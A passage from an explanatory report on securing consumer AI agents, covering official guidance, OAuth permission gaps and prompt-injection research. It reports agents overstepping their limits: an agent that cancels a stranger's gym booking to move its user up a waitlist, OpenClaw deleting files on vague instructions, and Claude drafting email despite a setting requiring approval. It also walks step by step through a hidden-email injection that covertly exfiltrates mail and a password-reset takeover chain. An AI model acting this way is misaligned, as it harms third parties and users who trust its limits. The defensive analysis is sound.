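Organisations have much more advice available to them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in four other countries, came out on 1 May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). The guide has separate chapters on designing, developing, deploying and operating agentic AI.

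Much of this advice concerns permissions that outlast the reason for granting them. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses. The attacker can then use the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because a trusted agent carried out each step.

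Something similar can happen at home. If the woman taps "Always allow" for email in October, that choice may still apply in December, when the agent reads a message from a scammer. Any email the agent then sends comes from her address, so her friends have little reason to doubt it. The AEPD addresses the same problem in much simpler terms when it advises people to review connections periodically.

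Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice in August while it worked with partners on formal guidance. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the advice is mainly for organisations that plan to give agents a lot of autonomy. The NCSC advises them to first decide how much autonomy an agent needs and write down what it may do and which "red lines" it must not cross.

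Besides keeping a person in the loop, the NCSC describes two looser arrangements. A person on the loop watches the agent and can step in. When people are out of the loop, the agent runs without human review. These terms also fit home use. Someone who approves each booking is in the loop, but if she goes to bed while the agent looks for cheaper hotels without asking her, she is out of it.

The NCSC also warns that an agent may lose important constraints during a long task, because the software compresses earlier text to make room for new text. Organisations may need to repeat critical instructions. An agent could lose the instruction "book nothing" that a home user typed at the start of a long conversation, which is another reason to set that limit in the agent's permissions.

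### Instructions that need an IT department

Some of this advice assumes skills or staff that a household doesn't have. The NCSC wants agents to run in sandboxes that block network connections by default and allow only those on an approved list. An OpenClaw user with some technical knowledge could attempt this on a spare laptop, but a Muse user can't, because Meta controls the computers Muse runs on. She can choose which accounts to connect, but has to trust Meta with the rest.

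Credentials are another example. IMDA recommends that an agent never see a real password or access key. The agent sends a request with a placeholder, and a separate service inserts the real credential from a secure store. Few people could build this at home. The AEPD advises users to keep passwords and card numbers out of the conversation and type them into the secure form themselves, which takes no technical skill but requires the user to be there.

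Even the lists for individuals include tasks for specialists. CSA tells individuals to regularly replace API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to other programs, and OAuth tokens, which let one service access an account on another. PCPD tells users to check plug-ins for malicious code and to avoid any they can't establish are safe. Most people can follow only the second instruction.

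The advice on software updates is also confusing. PCPD and CSA both tell users to keep the agent up to date, while ThaiCERT's page recommends turning off automatic updates for extensions, in case an attacker has tampered with one. The recommendations are compatible, since one concerns the agent and the other its extensions, but a user following both would have to update the agent promptly and decide whether each new version of an extension was safe.

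Monitoring takes people as well as software. The NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for an agent, watching high-risk activity in real time, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. At home, the same person grants access, approves actions, reads the history and deals with any damage, without a colleague to notice what they miss.

Stopping an agent can also be harder than it sounds. The NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", which may mean cutting network access as well as ending the AI process. For a home user, the nearest equivalent is to stop the agent and then disconnect its accounts, as Singapore's November advisory recommends. The AEPD tells people to learn where those controls are in advance, so that they can find them in an emergency.

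CSA left some other instructions for organisations out of its list for individuals, although they would work well at home. For example, it tells organisations to test the approval step before they rely on it. IMDA suggests asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking whether it pauses, shows a preview and waits for approval before it deletes anything. Anyone could try this in a few minutes with a folder of unneeded copies.

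CSA also advises organisations to use several agents with narrow jobs instead of one with broad access. A home user could keep an agent that reads her email separate from one that can spend money, if her products allow it. The NCSC suggests trying agents during office hours before letting them run at night. A home user could adapt this even more easily, by giving the agent its first standing assignment on a Saturday morning, when she is awake to watch it.

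## Access to accounts, files and payments

The common advice in warnings about agents is to limit what the agent can access. How well users can do this depends on how they grant access. They can connect an account, let the agent sign in to a website, share a folder, save a card or install an add-on, and some of these leave them with much more control than others.

### How a user hands over access

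Suppose the woman planning her weekend by the sea connects Gmail to ChatGPT. She chooses a Google account, sees the permissions ChatGPT is requesting, called scopes, and approves or refuses them. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review the list before approving. Google keeps her password and gives ChatGPT a token, a digital pass that records her consent, what the pass covers and how long it lasts. This process follows a standard called OAuth, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes as a way to give other companies' software access without sharing credentials.

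The permissions given to AI agents can be broad. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included*, ChatGPT's Gmail permission lets it read, compose and send email, and excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Its calendar permission lets it read and change entries, while its Contacts permission is read-only.

OpenAI explains that ChatGPT's permission settings don't change the access Google has granted. If a user picks "Allow read actions", ChatGPT will ask before it sends an email, but its Google access token still permits sending. The setting protects the user only as long as OpenAI's software enforces it, because Google would accept the email whether or not the user approved it.

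A signed-in browser has no list of scopes, so the agent can do more or less whatever the website lets the account holder do. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that when a Dot signs in with a login saved in the password manager 1Password, the AI model never sees the password. But the user approves the login only once, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires. A woman who lets her Dot sign in to a hotel chain's website to check one price may also have given it access to her past stays, her home address and any card the chain keeps on file. OpenAI does require the user to take over to change a password or transfer money, and it designed Dots to ask before they pay or book.

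An AI agent on a computer can have access to one folder or almost everything. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, requests access to particular folders, while OpenClaw starts with the privileges of its owner's user account. *When AI Agents Go Rogue on Your Machine*, an opinion piece from the Canadian technology law clinic CIPPIC, quotes the security firm Palo Alto Networks as saying that this access includes login credentials, browser history and cookies as well as files. Cookies keep people signed in to websites, so an agent that can copy them may not need a password.

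Payment can be the narrowest kind of access to give an agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that after a user approves a purchase in ChatGPT Wallet, the payment network issues a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. A card saved in the user's account with a shop is riskier, because an agent signed in to that account can charge the card without knowing its number.

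Add-ons can widen an agent's access without looking like permissions. According to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), Dots connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, and many of those apps have their own connection screens. An OpenClaw skill can use whatever the agent can already reach. CIPPIC reports that Cisco examined a top-ranked skill and found it was effectively malware that silently sent users' data elsewhere. Its high ranking would have reassured anyone trying to install only popular, well-reviewed skills.

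### How permissions combine

Access to one account can open others. An agent that can read email and use a browser could get into a shopping account like this:

1. It opens the shop's sign-in page and selects "Forgot password?"
2. The shop emails a reset link to the account's owner.
3. The agent reads the email and opens the link.
4. It sets a new password and signs in.

Read-only access to an inbox doesn't stop an agent from resetting the owner's password at a shop, because the agent only has to read the reset email. The shop would prevent this if it also required a code from the owner's phone. OpenAI's rule that users change passwords themselves would also prevent it, if the rule works as intended. OpenClaw leaves it to the owner to set such limits.

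An agent with access to someone's inbox may be able to reset the passwords of accounts that use that address for recovery. It would have little reason to do this on an ordinary errand, though it might try if it couldn't sign in to a hotel account. An attacker who had taken control of the agent would have much more reason. Anyone deciding whether to connect an inbox should therefore consider those accounts as well as the messages.

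Combining untrusted content, private data and the ability to act is also dangerous, and the AEPD advises against it. Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, calls a very similar combination the "lethal trifecta", according to Krebs on Security (2026). The woman might grant the three on different days and through different screens. Each request could look reasonable, and she might never see them listed together.

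Agents also collect credentials in one place. Krebs on Security reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. If the owner has misconfigured the page, a stranger can read every credential the agent uses and months of private messages from connected chat services.

### What the trip needs and what the connections offer

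The table compares the access needed for the weekend trip with what the woman would grant through ChatGPT. The Google entries draw on Notebookcheck and OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*.

| Task | Access the task needs | Access the connection gives | The difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a free weekend | Which days next month are busy | Reading and changing calendar entries | Other months, the details of each entry, and the ability to change them |
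| Find hotels she liked | A few booking confirmations | Reading the whole mailbox | Medical letters, bank notices, password-reset links |
| Tell her friend | One message to one person | Composing and sending any email | Messages to anyone, from her address |
| Fill in her address | One file | Files her Google Drive account can open | Every other file, including those that friends have shared with her |
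| Pay for the hotel and train | Two purchases, under $600 in total | One purchase at a time, after she approves it in Wallet | Very little, but nothing enforces the $600 total |

The gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what its task requires is largest for email. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces such gaps to the way OAuth works. An OAuth scope covers a type of operation, such as sending email, while a task calls for a particular one, such as sending the hotel's address to one friend. Google can't distinguish a message the user asked for from any other message the scope allows. The paper argues that narrower scopes cannot fix this, because some limits depend on the task itself. For example, "Email the friend whose name is in the calendar for that weekend" has no fixed recipient until the agent has read the calendar.

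That is a good reason to develop something better than OAuth, but narrower scopes would still help a home user a lot. A permission to read only messages with the label "Travel" wouldn't match the task exactly, but it would exclude nearly all of her medical letters. Such permissions may take a while to become available. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research, describes the scopes in emerging industry standards for agents as coarse-grained.

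### Can a user grant only the minimum?

A user can limit Claude Cowork to one folder on her computer. ChatGPT's access to Google Drive is harder to limit. OpenAI's FAQ describes limits on Drive content only for Enterprise workspaces, where an administrator can block entire shared drives or make My Drive unavailable but can't set limits for individual folders.

The FAQ describes no way to restrict ChatGPT to one Gmail label either. A user can create a task that runs when she receives an email from a certain sender or with a certain subject, but these conditions only determine when the task starts. The task still has the access she granted when she connected the account.

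Wallet has no spending cap yet, and for now the user has to approve every purchase. That gives her more control over each one than a cap would, but she has to keep track of the total herself. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over to their agents completely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Sellers can also refuse purchases by agents. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon doesn't let them buy on its site.

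She can more easily see what she has granted. ChatGPT lists her connected accounts and lets her choose different settings for each, and a Dot's Activity view shows the steps it took on a task. But according to Xcelcor, users currently can't view or delete individual Dot memories.

Revoking access takes several steps in different places. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading new mail, but past conversations and saved memories remain until the user deletes them. To sign a Dot out of websites, the user also has to clear the cookies separately in the cloud browser's settings. Xcelcor found no instructions for removing a login saved in ChatGPT's own password manager.

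### What researchers found when they tested permissions

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems and proposals that let users set an agent's permissions: eight peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and one open-source project. They also tested five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

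For each product, the researchers started with a new account and a clean browser or computer. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder, then assigned tasks such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting. Finally, they revoked the access and checked whether the agent could still do the work.

Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users edit or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals turn a user's past decisions into rules without letting the user prevent or undo this. If a user let such a system email one hotel, it might treat that decision as permission to email other hotels.

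The commercial agents generally did better, but there were serious exceptions. Users of Claude Cowork could not revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without access, but an old session kept it and could use it again if the user reopened that session, despite a warning in the app that suggested otherwise. The only permanent fixes the researchers found were using the operating system's controls, where those existed, or uninstalling the app. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings.

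The researchers set Claude to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but it created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who followed the standard advice and chose the right setting would still have been wrong about what the agent would do.

None of the 21 proposals combined low user effort, formally precise rules and predictable enforcement. The commercial products mostly let users choose between frequent approval requests and review by another AI model, which they could do little to control.

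Some of these results are already out of date. The researchers did the main tests in May and June, before Muse and Dots came out. They found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode, but OpenAI now describes several. A Dot's browser also has settings for website access, which agent mode lacked. Still, the problems probably extend beyond the two companies tested. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, who also found overly broad permissions and deceptive or missing options for revoking access.

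### What OpenClaw users say about access

On Reddit, people who use agents worry about access. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw between 31 January and 26 April 2026. They used a language model to pick out first-person accounts and label each one by what the writer cared about, which part of the agent was involved, whether the writer got what they wanted, and what happened as a result. This left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 described an outcome.

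The researchers group concerns such as privacy, security and control of data under "Bounded Reach", meaning what an agent may access and who controls that access. Of the 2,425 posts in this group that described an outcome, 719 (30%) described exposure to risk, the most common outcome. The researchers found that these users wrote about access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. One user was afraid to connect OpenClaw to a company's data, and another wondered whether it could indirectly reach anything outside its workspace.

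The evidence for this finding is weaker than the totals suggest. The "risk exposure" count of 719 includes both harm that had happened and harm that a writer clearly expected. The researchers distinguished the two by reading a random sample of 20 excerpts from those posts. That is enough to show a common way of talking about risk, but not how often OpenClaw did damage. Reddit users who install experimental software are also unlikely to be typical of Muse users.

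Other users in the study were giving OpenClaw more access so that it could do more on its own. One was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. In posts about autonomy and similar values, 77% of writers got what they wanted, compared with 44% in posts about the agent's reach.

Ma and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's users mostly decide what it can access when they install it. Someone who follows advice on access after giving the agent its first task may therefore have to undo some of those choices. Some users who set limits at the start still described the agent doing useful work. One ran OpenClaw on a rented server to keep it away from personal files.

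### The case for broad access

The main objection to least privilege is that an agent with little access can't do much. Krebs on Security says OpenClaw "is most useful when it has complete access to your digital life". The same is true of much of what OpenAI advertises. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The Dot could hardly notice the price drop without access to the user's purchases.

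The rule of granting only the access a task needs can also be hard to apply, because someone has to know what the task needs. In *Authorization use cases*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, Chen et al. (2026) explain that OAuth mainly assumes a person is present and approves a fixed set of permissions at the start. In a later version, they add that the exact permissions may become clear only as the agent works. Britain's privacy regulator, quoted by CIPPIC, warns that it becomes harder to establish what is "necessary" when the scope of an agent's activities is uncertain. A Dot that looks for ways to help before anyone asks is an extreme case, because there is no task from which to judge what access it needs.

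These are good arguments against expecting a perfect fit, but a user can still avoid a lot of unnecessary access. She can give the agent a separate account, as Singapore's agencies suggest for email. The woman could open a second Google account for her agent, forward three hotel confirmations to it, and share her main calendar with it, showing only when she is busy. This does what the missing Gmail label and calendar settings would have done, and password-reset links still go to her main inbox, which the agent can't see. Setup takes perhaps half an hour, and she would miss some of the unrequested help, since a receipt for a television would probably go to her main inbox.

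Read-only access keeps more of that help. According to Reynar, Dots already use read-only tools when they look through connected apps in the background. A Dot can notice the cheaper television with these tools and needs further permission only to request the refund. The Next Web reported that since May, some ChatGPT subscribers in the US have been able to link their bank accounts through Plaid, a financial data company. ChatGPT can read balances and transactions but cannot move money, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Lets ChatGPT Pro Users Link Bank Accounts for Finance Planning*. But read-only access does not protect privacy, and an agent with read-only access to email can still see the reset links.

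Temporary access suits a job with a clear end. The woman could connect her main inbox on Saturday morning, let the agent find the hotels, and disconnect it before lunch. She would have to remember to disconnect it and to delete any conversations or memories she didn't want ChatGPT to keep. She wouldn't need to do this for payments made with Wallet's substitute cards, because each card follows a single approval. An agent that watches for price drops all year needs access all year, so she would have to rely on a separate account or read-only access instead.

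## Instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages

Limiting an agent's access matters partly because people other than its user can influence what it does by hiding instructions, called prompt injections, in what it reads. Six of the nine official warnings compared earlier mention this danger. Prompt injection works differently from the scams most people know, so some familiar advice doesn't help much.

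### How an email becomes an instruction

Suppose the woman has booked her hotel by the sea and asks her agent, "What time can we check in?" Her mailbox holds the hotel's confirmation and another email from a stranger posing as the hotel. If she opened the second email, she would see a note about parking. The stranger also used invisible text in it to ask AI agents for copies of her recent emails.

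1. The agent searches her mailbox for the hotel's name.
2. The mail service returns both emails, including the invisible passage.
3. The agent's software adds them to the text the language model is working from, which already includes her question.
4. The model produces the next step. If the attack works, that step is a tool call to send her recent emails to the stranger.
5. The mail service sends them, because the agent has permission to send.
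6. The agent returns to her question and tells her that check-in starts at three.

The user gets the right answer, which gives her no reason to suspect anything. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls this a "covert" success and finds that it depends on whether the agent goes back to the user's task afterwards.

The attacker didn't need her password, and she didn't click on anything. But the fifth step would have failed if she had connected her email without giving the agent permission to send messages.

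### Why models confuse instructions with data

In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explained the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing the problem with an older attack on databases. In an SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form that asks for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

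A language model has no such separation. It works from one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The developer's rules, the woman's question and the stranger's email are all part of that sequence. Developers can label the email as data, or train the model to prioritize the user's instructions. Both make an attack less likely to work, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the email.

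Developers also can't just train a model to ignore every instruction it finds. The woman might want her agent to follow the hotel's directions for confirming her arrival time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *BrowseSafe++* that web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. The model has to distinguish the instructions that serve the user's request from those that don't, and an attacker can write an instruction that seems to serve it.

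David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary programs, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He advises developers to make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

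### What makes an injection serious

The hotel email relied on all three things the AEPD advises against combining: untrusted content, private data and the ability to act. Without access to the rest of her mailbox, the agent would have had little to leak, although it might still have sent messages in her name. If it had been unable to send messages or take any other action, the stranger could have influenced only its answer.

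An agent can send data out in many ways, such as typing it into a web form or including it in the address of a page it opens. The attack that ThaiCERT described used a chat app's link preview. So an agent with read-only access to email can still leak messages if it also has a browser.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a simpler test, under which any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. This is reasonable for most consumer agents, since almost any inbox or website contains something a stranger wrote.

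Even an injection that changes only an answer can cost money. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested shopping agents in a simulated online shop. The attackers could change only what real customers and sellers control, such as reviews, ratings and product details. Attacks aimed at the shopper, which included unwanted purchases and leaks of personal information, succeeded in about half of the runs. The agent usually completed the shopper's errand too, so a shopper who checked only that the right item had arrived would have missed the attack.

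### How it compares with phishing

Criminals have started combining prompt injection with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to hand over money or passwords. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the person and the person's AI assistant. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another firm, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October. The emails, mostly addressed to financial controllers, contained fake invoices for about $88,000. They also contained instructions that an AI agent could read, written in characters that don't show up on a screen.

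Web pages also contain injections. The security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Chen and colleagues searched pages that a browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. Automated filters selected about 1.1 million suspicious pages, and three AI models then judged by vote that 58,036 of them contained injections. This shows that agents come across injections in normal use, but it doesn't show what share of all web pages contain them, because the models checked only suspicious pages.

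Phishing and prompt injection both rely on plausible stories and are easy to send in bulk. Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. But a phishing email has to fool a person, who may notice something odd and delete it, while an injection only has to reach the agent. If the woman ignores a phishing email, she is normally safe, but an injection she ignored in March is still in her mailbox when her agent searches it in October.

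People also differ in what fools them, whereas many agents run on the same model and may fall for the same attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks that worked on one web agent could also work on others unchanged.

### How often attacks succeed

Success rates vary widely with the model, its safeguards and the attacker. The table gives results published between June and November 2026, including several from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the first two tests with attacks from its public competitions. The rates aren't directly comparable, because some count single attempts and others count tasks on which at least one of several attempts worked.

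| Test | Agent or model | What the attacker could do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, in Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Make 15 attempts, drawn from 1,804 known attacks | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan, in OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Make 15 attempts, drawn from 1,810 known attacks | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, browser | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork | Reuse attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% of attempts without safeguards, 0% with them |
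| Anthropic, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | Train attack software on the test scenarios | 56.87% of attempts without extra protection, 12.80% with it |
| OpenAI, email | Dots | Send 16,600 hostile emails | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, unchanged | Seven models | Reuse injections found on real websites | 0.49–4.00% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, revised | The same seven models | Revise each injection, with up to 64 attempts | 30.66–95.41% of tasks |
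| Zhang and colleagues | Web agents with added defences | Revise a pop-up up to 10 times, using feedback from the defence | About 92% |
| Wang and colleagues | Two web agents using GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash | Write reviews and product details | 41.67–68.59% |

Chen and colleagues found that attacks on the same models and tasks succeeded more often when the attacker could learn from each failure. Claude Sonnet 5 held up best against these repeated attacks, with 30.66% of tasks eventually compromised. A criminal who sends one untested email to thousands of people is closer to the conditions that produced the lower rates, but one who buys a subscription and practises on their own agent can get some of the feedback that produced the higher rates. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

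Attackers can also change an agent's answer more easily than they can make it take an action. After revision, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the attacker wanted a false or altered answer, but on only 7.90% of tasks where the agent had to change something such as a file or message. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%.

Zhang and colleagues' 92% is a worst case. Their attacker knew how each defence worked, and an attack using a fake sign-in page counted as successful once the agent had typed anything into the page. By contrast, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that handwritten attacks never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. That result comes from 16 attack runs per model, excluding a banking task, so the true success rate could still be several percent.

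The successful attacks behind Fable 5.1's highest rate all came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safety filter had diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to that model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself led to a successful attack. Users encounter the same diversions in Anthropic's products, so a test of the newest model alone would not reflect what they use.

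For the woman with a Dot, OpenAI's email test is the most relevant. OpenAI ran 100 simulations, each with 334 harmless emails and 166 hostile ones, and no attack succeeded. It then let the attacker refine individual emails over 2,638 attempts, again without success. These results are impressive, but the attacks came from a version of GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injections, so other attackers might find weaknesses that it misses. Human testers initially found problems with how Dots handled sensitive information and how they asked users for confirmation. OpenAI fixed these problems in the scenarios it tested, but says it is still working on known vulnerabilities.

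Some people think the problem is close to being solved, at least in browsers. The Decoder reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios when safeguards were on. It also reported that attackers had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's general test. Anthropic's September report put that rate at 4.8%, but the newer test included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains much of the increase. A very low rate means that an agent resists the attacks people have collected so far, but David C's argument still applies to attacks they haven't collected.

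### How small rates add up

A small chance of failure can become a large one if an agent reads enough hostile messages. If each message has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the messages are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each hostile message has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that 200 of them all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. These figures are an illustration, not a measured risk for any product.

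| Chance of success per message | 10 hostile messages | 200 hostile messages | 1,000 hostile messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |

Some test results follow this pattern closely. In Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1, five of 7,124 attempts succeeded, or about 0.07%. The formula gives a success rate of 0.7% after 10 attempts and just over 1% after 15, compared with Gray Swan's estimates of 0.7% and 1.0%.

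In other tests, the risk grows more slowly than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported that attackers compromised an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 17.8% of first attempts when it operated a computer through its screen. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached about 95% after 15 attempts, but it was 78.6% after 200, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Similarly, an attacker who keeps resending an email that has already failed is not making independent attempts.

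The 63% is probably also too high for a Dot reading email. When a test finds no successes, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at three divided by the number of attempts. For OpenAI's 16,600 emails, that is about 0.018%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 200 messages is 3.5%. This assumes that the emails were independent and as good as a real attacker's, and neither is certain. An agent that uses a weaker model could be at much greater risk.

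An attacker can profit from an attack success rate low enough to reassure an individual user. If an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time, an email that reaches a thousand agents would compromise about five of them.

### Why watching for suspicious messages isn't enough

"Watch for suspicious messages" is good advice for people who read their own email, but an agent's user often doesn't read what the agent reads. The woman's agent might open 40 hotel pages and a dozen old emails while she makes dinner.

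Looking at the same document may not help either. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes asking two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, to solve an algebra quiz. The page showed five questions and an optional challenge. Howard's team had added another problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. The problem was harmless, but a teacher could have read the page several times without finding it.

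Lists of warning signs can also miss an injection that looks ordinary. Zhang and colleagues used pop-ups that asked the agent to sign in again, prove it was human or allow notifications. Most people see requests like these every week. The harmful part was the address the button linked to, which didn't appear on the screen.

Software that looks for known phrases has the same problem. David C warns against relying on it because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. When Chen and colleagues converted web pages to a simplified text format, AI models' detection of blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions fell by about 4 percentage points. Detection of some subtler attacks, including false claims about the user's preferences, fell by 14 to 16 points.

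More sensitive detectors cause false alarms. GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model at detecting injections in Chen and colleagues' test, but it flagged about 14% of harmless pages. Users who saw warnings on one harmless page in seven would probably start to ignore them.

There is only weak evidence that users can protect an agent by telling it to beware of hidden instructions. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it as an attack when the researchers asked in a separate test. A model that can recognise an attack can therefore still follow it while working on a task. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which warnings in an agent's instructions gave little or no protection. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks even when its instructions encouraged it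 to follow directions on web pages. Its resistance seems to have come from training, which a user can't change.

### What a user can do

The most useful step is to separate reading from acting. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A user wouldn't let a stranger who emailed her send messages from her account, so an agent shouldn't be able to send them while it is reading strangers' emails.

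She could split the work, as CSA advises organisations to do, by having one agent read her email and another, with no access to her mailbox, make bookings. The first agent finds the name of the hotel she liked, and she types it into the second. Typing a name and a date is safer than pasting in a whole email, which might contain the hidden text. This takes her an extra minute or two per task and loses much of the convenience of having one agent do everything, so splitting the work makes most sense for tasks that involve money or sensitive information.

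She can also **limit what the agent reads**. She could give it the addresses of three hotel websites instead of asking it to search the web, and upload one confirmation instead of connecting her mailbox. This leaves an attacker fewer places to hide something. But even a trustworthy website can contain text from people she has no reason to trust. Wang and colleagues' attacks came through reviews and product details in an ordinary shop, and an attacker can buy an advertisement on a respectable site. She may therefore prefer to read the hotel reviews herself.

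She can **keep the agent logged out** while it browses. An injection on a hotel page could still make the agent recommend the wrong hotel, but it couldn't use her account there or copy her past bookings. An agent that doesn't have her password also can't type it into a fake sign-in page. She would lose member prices while comparing hotels, but she could sign in herself to book.

The product's own protections are worth keeping on. In Anthropic's browser test, 29 of 1,100 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards, and none succeeded in auto mode. Auto mode checks both incoming content and outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past two separate systems.

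Sometimes the agent will notice an attack and tell her. In the tests that OpenAI inspected, Dots often held back from risky actions and notified the user or asked what to do. If her agent reports a strange request in an email from the hotel, she shouldn't try to check it by replying to that email or asking the agent whether it looks genuine. She can follow the usual advice about phishing and call the hotel on a number from its own website.

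## Unintended actions and actions that cannot be undone

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. It may guess wrongly what a vague request means, reach the goal in a way the user would never have accepted, or lose track of a rule partway through a long task. How serious the harm is depends largely on whether the user can undo the result.

### Vague requests

People leave a lot out when they ask for something. In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw 34 tasks covering six kinds of risk and recorded each step it took. In one task, a user rushing out of the door asks it to clean up a folder of exported data, delete "the large files that are causing lag" and apply a new default configuration to whatever remains. The user doesn't say what the new configuration is, and the large files might include the only backup as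 well as useless duplicates.

OpenClaw handled 58.9% of the 34 tasks safely, but it handled none of the tasks with ambiguous instructions safely. Each time, it guessed the missing details and did something drastic, such as deleting a broad set of files, without asking first. There were only a handful of these tasks, each contained a trap, and the researchers used a single model, MiniMax M2.1. Newer models may well ask more questions.

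Even at a much lower failure rate, the risk adds up over many tasks, as it does with prompt injection. If the failure rate is 5% per task, the chance of at least one unsafe result in 50 independent tasks is about 92%.

A user can leave less to guesswork by asking for a milder action, such as "Move files over one gigabyte to a folder called 'To check' and delete nothing." She still relies on the agent to follow the instruction, but if it moves the wrong files, she can move them back.

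### A stranger's place at the gym

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked OpenClaw to book his morning gym classes because he found it a chore. The agent found a way to book much further ahead than the gym allowed. (Accounts differ on whether this was weeks or months.)

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) describes a man named Andrew who was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked an AI agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person who was first in line, and the cancellation went through. The agent then told Andrew that he had moved up to third.

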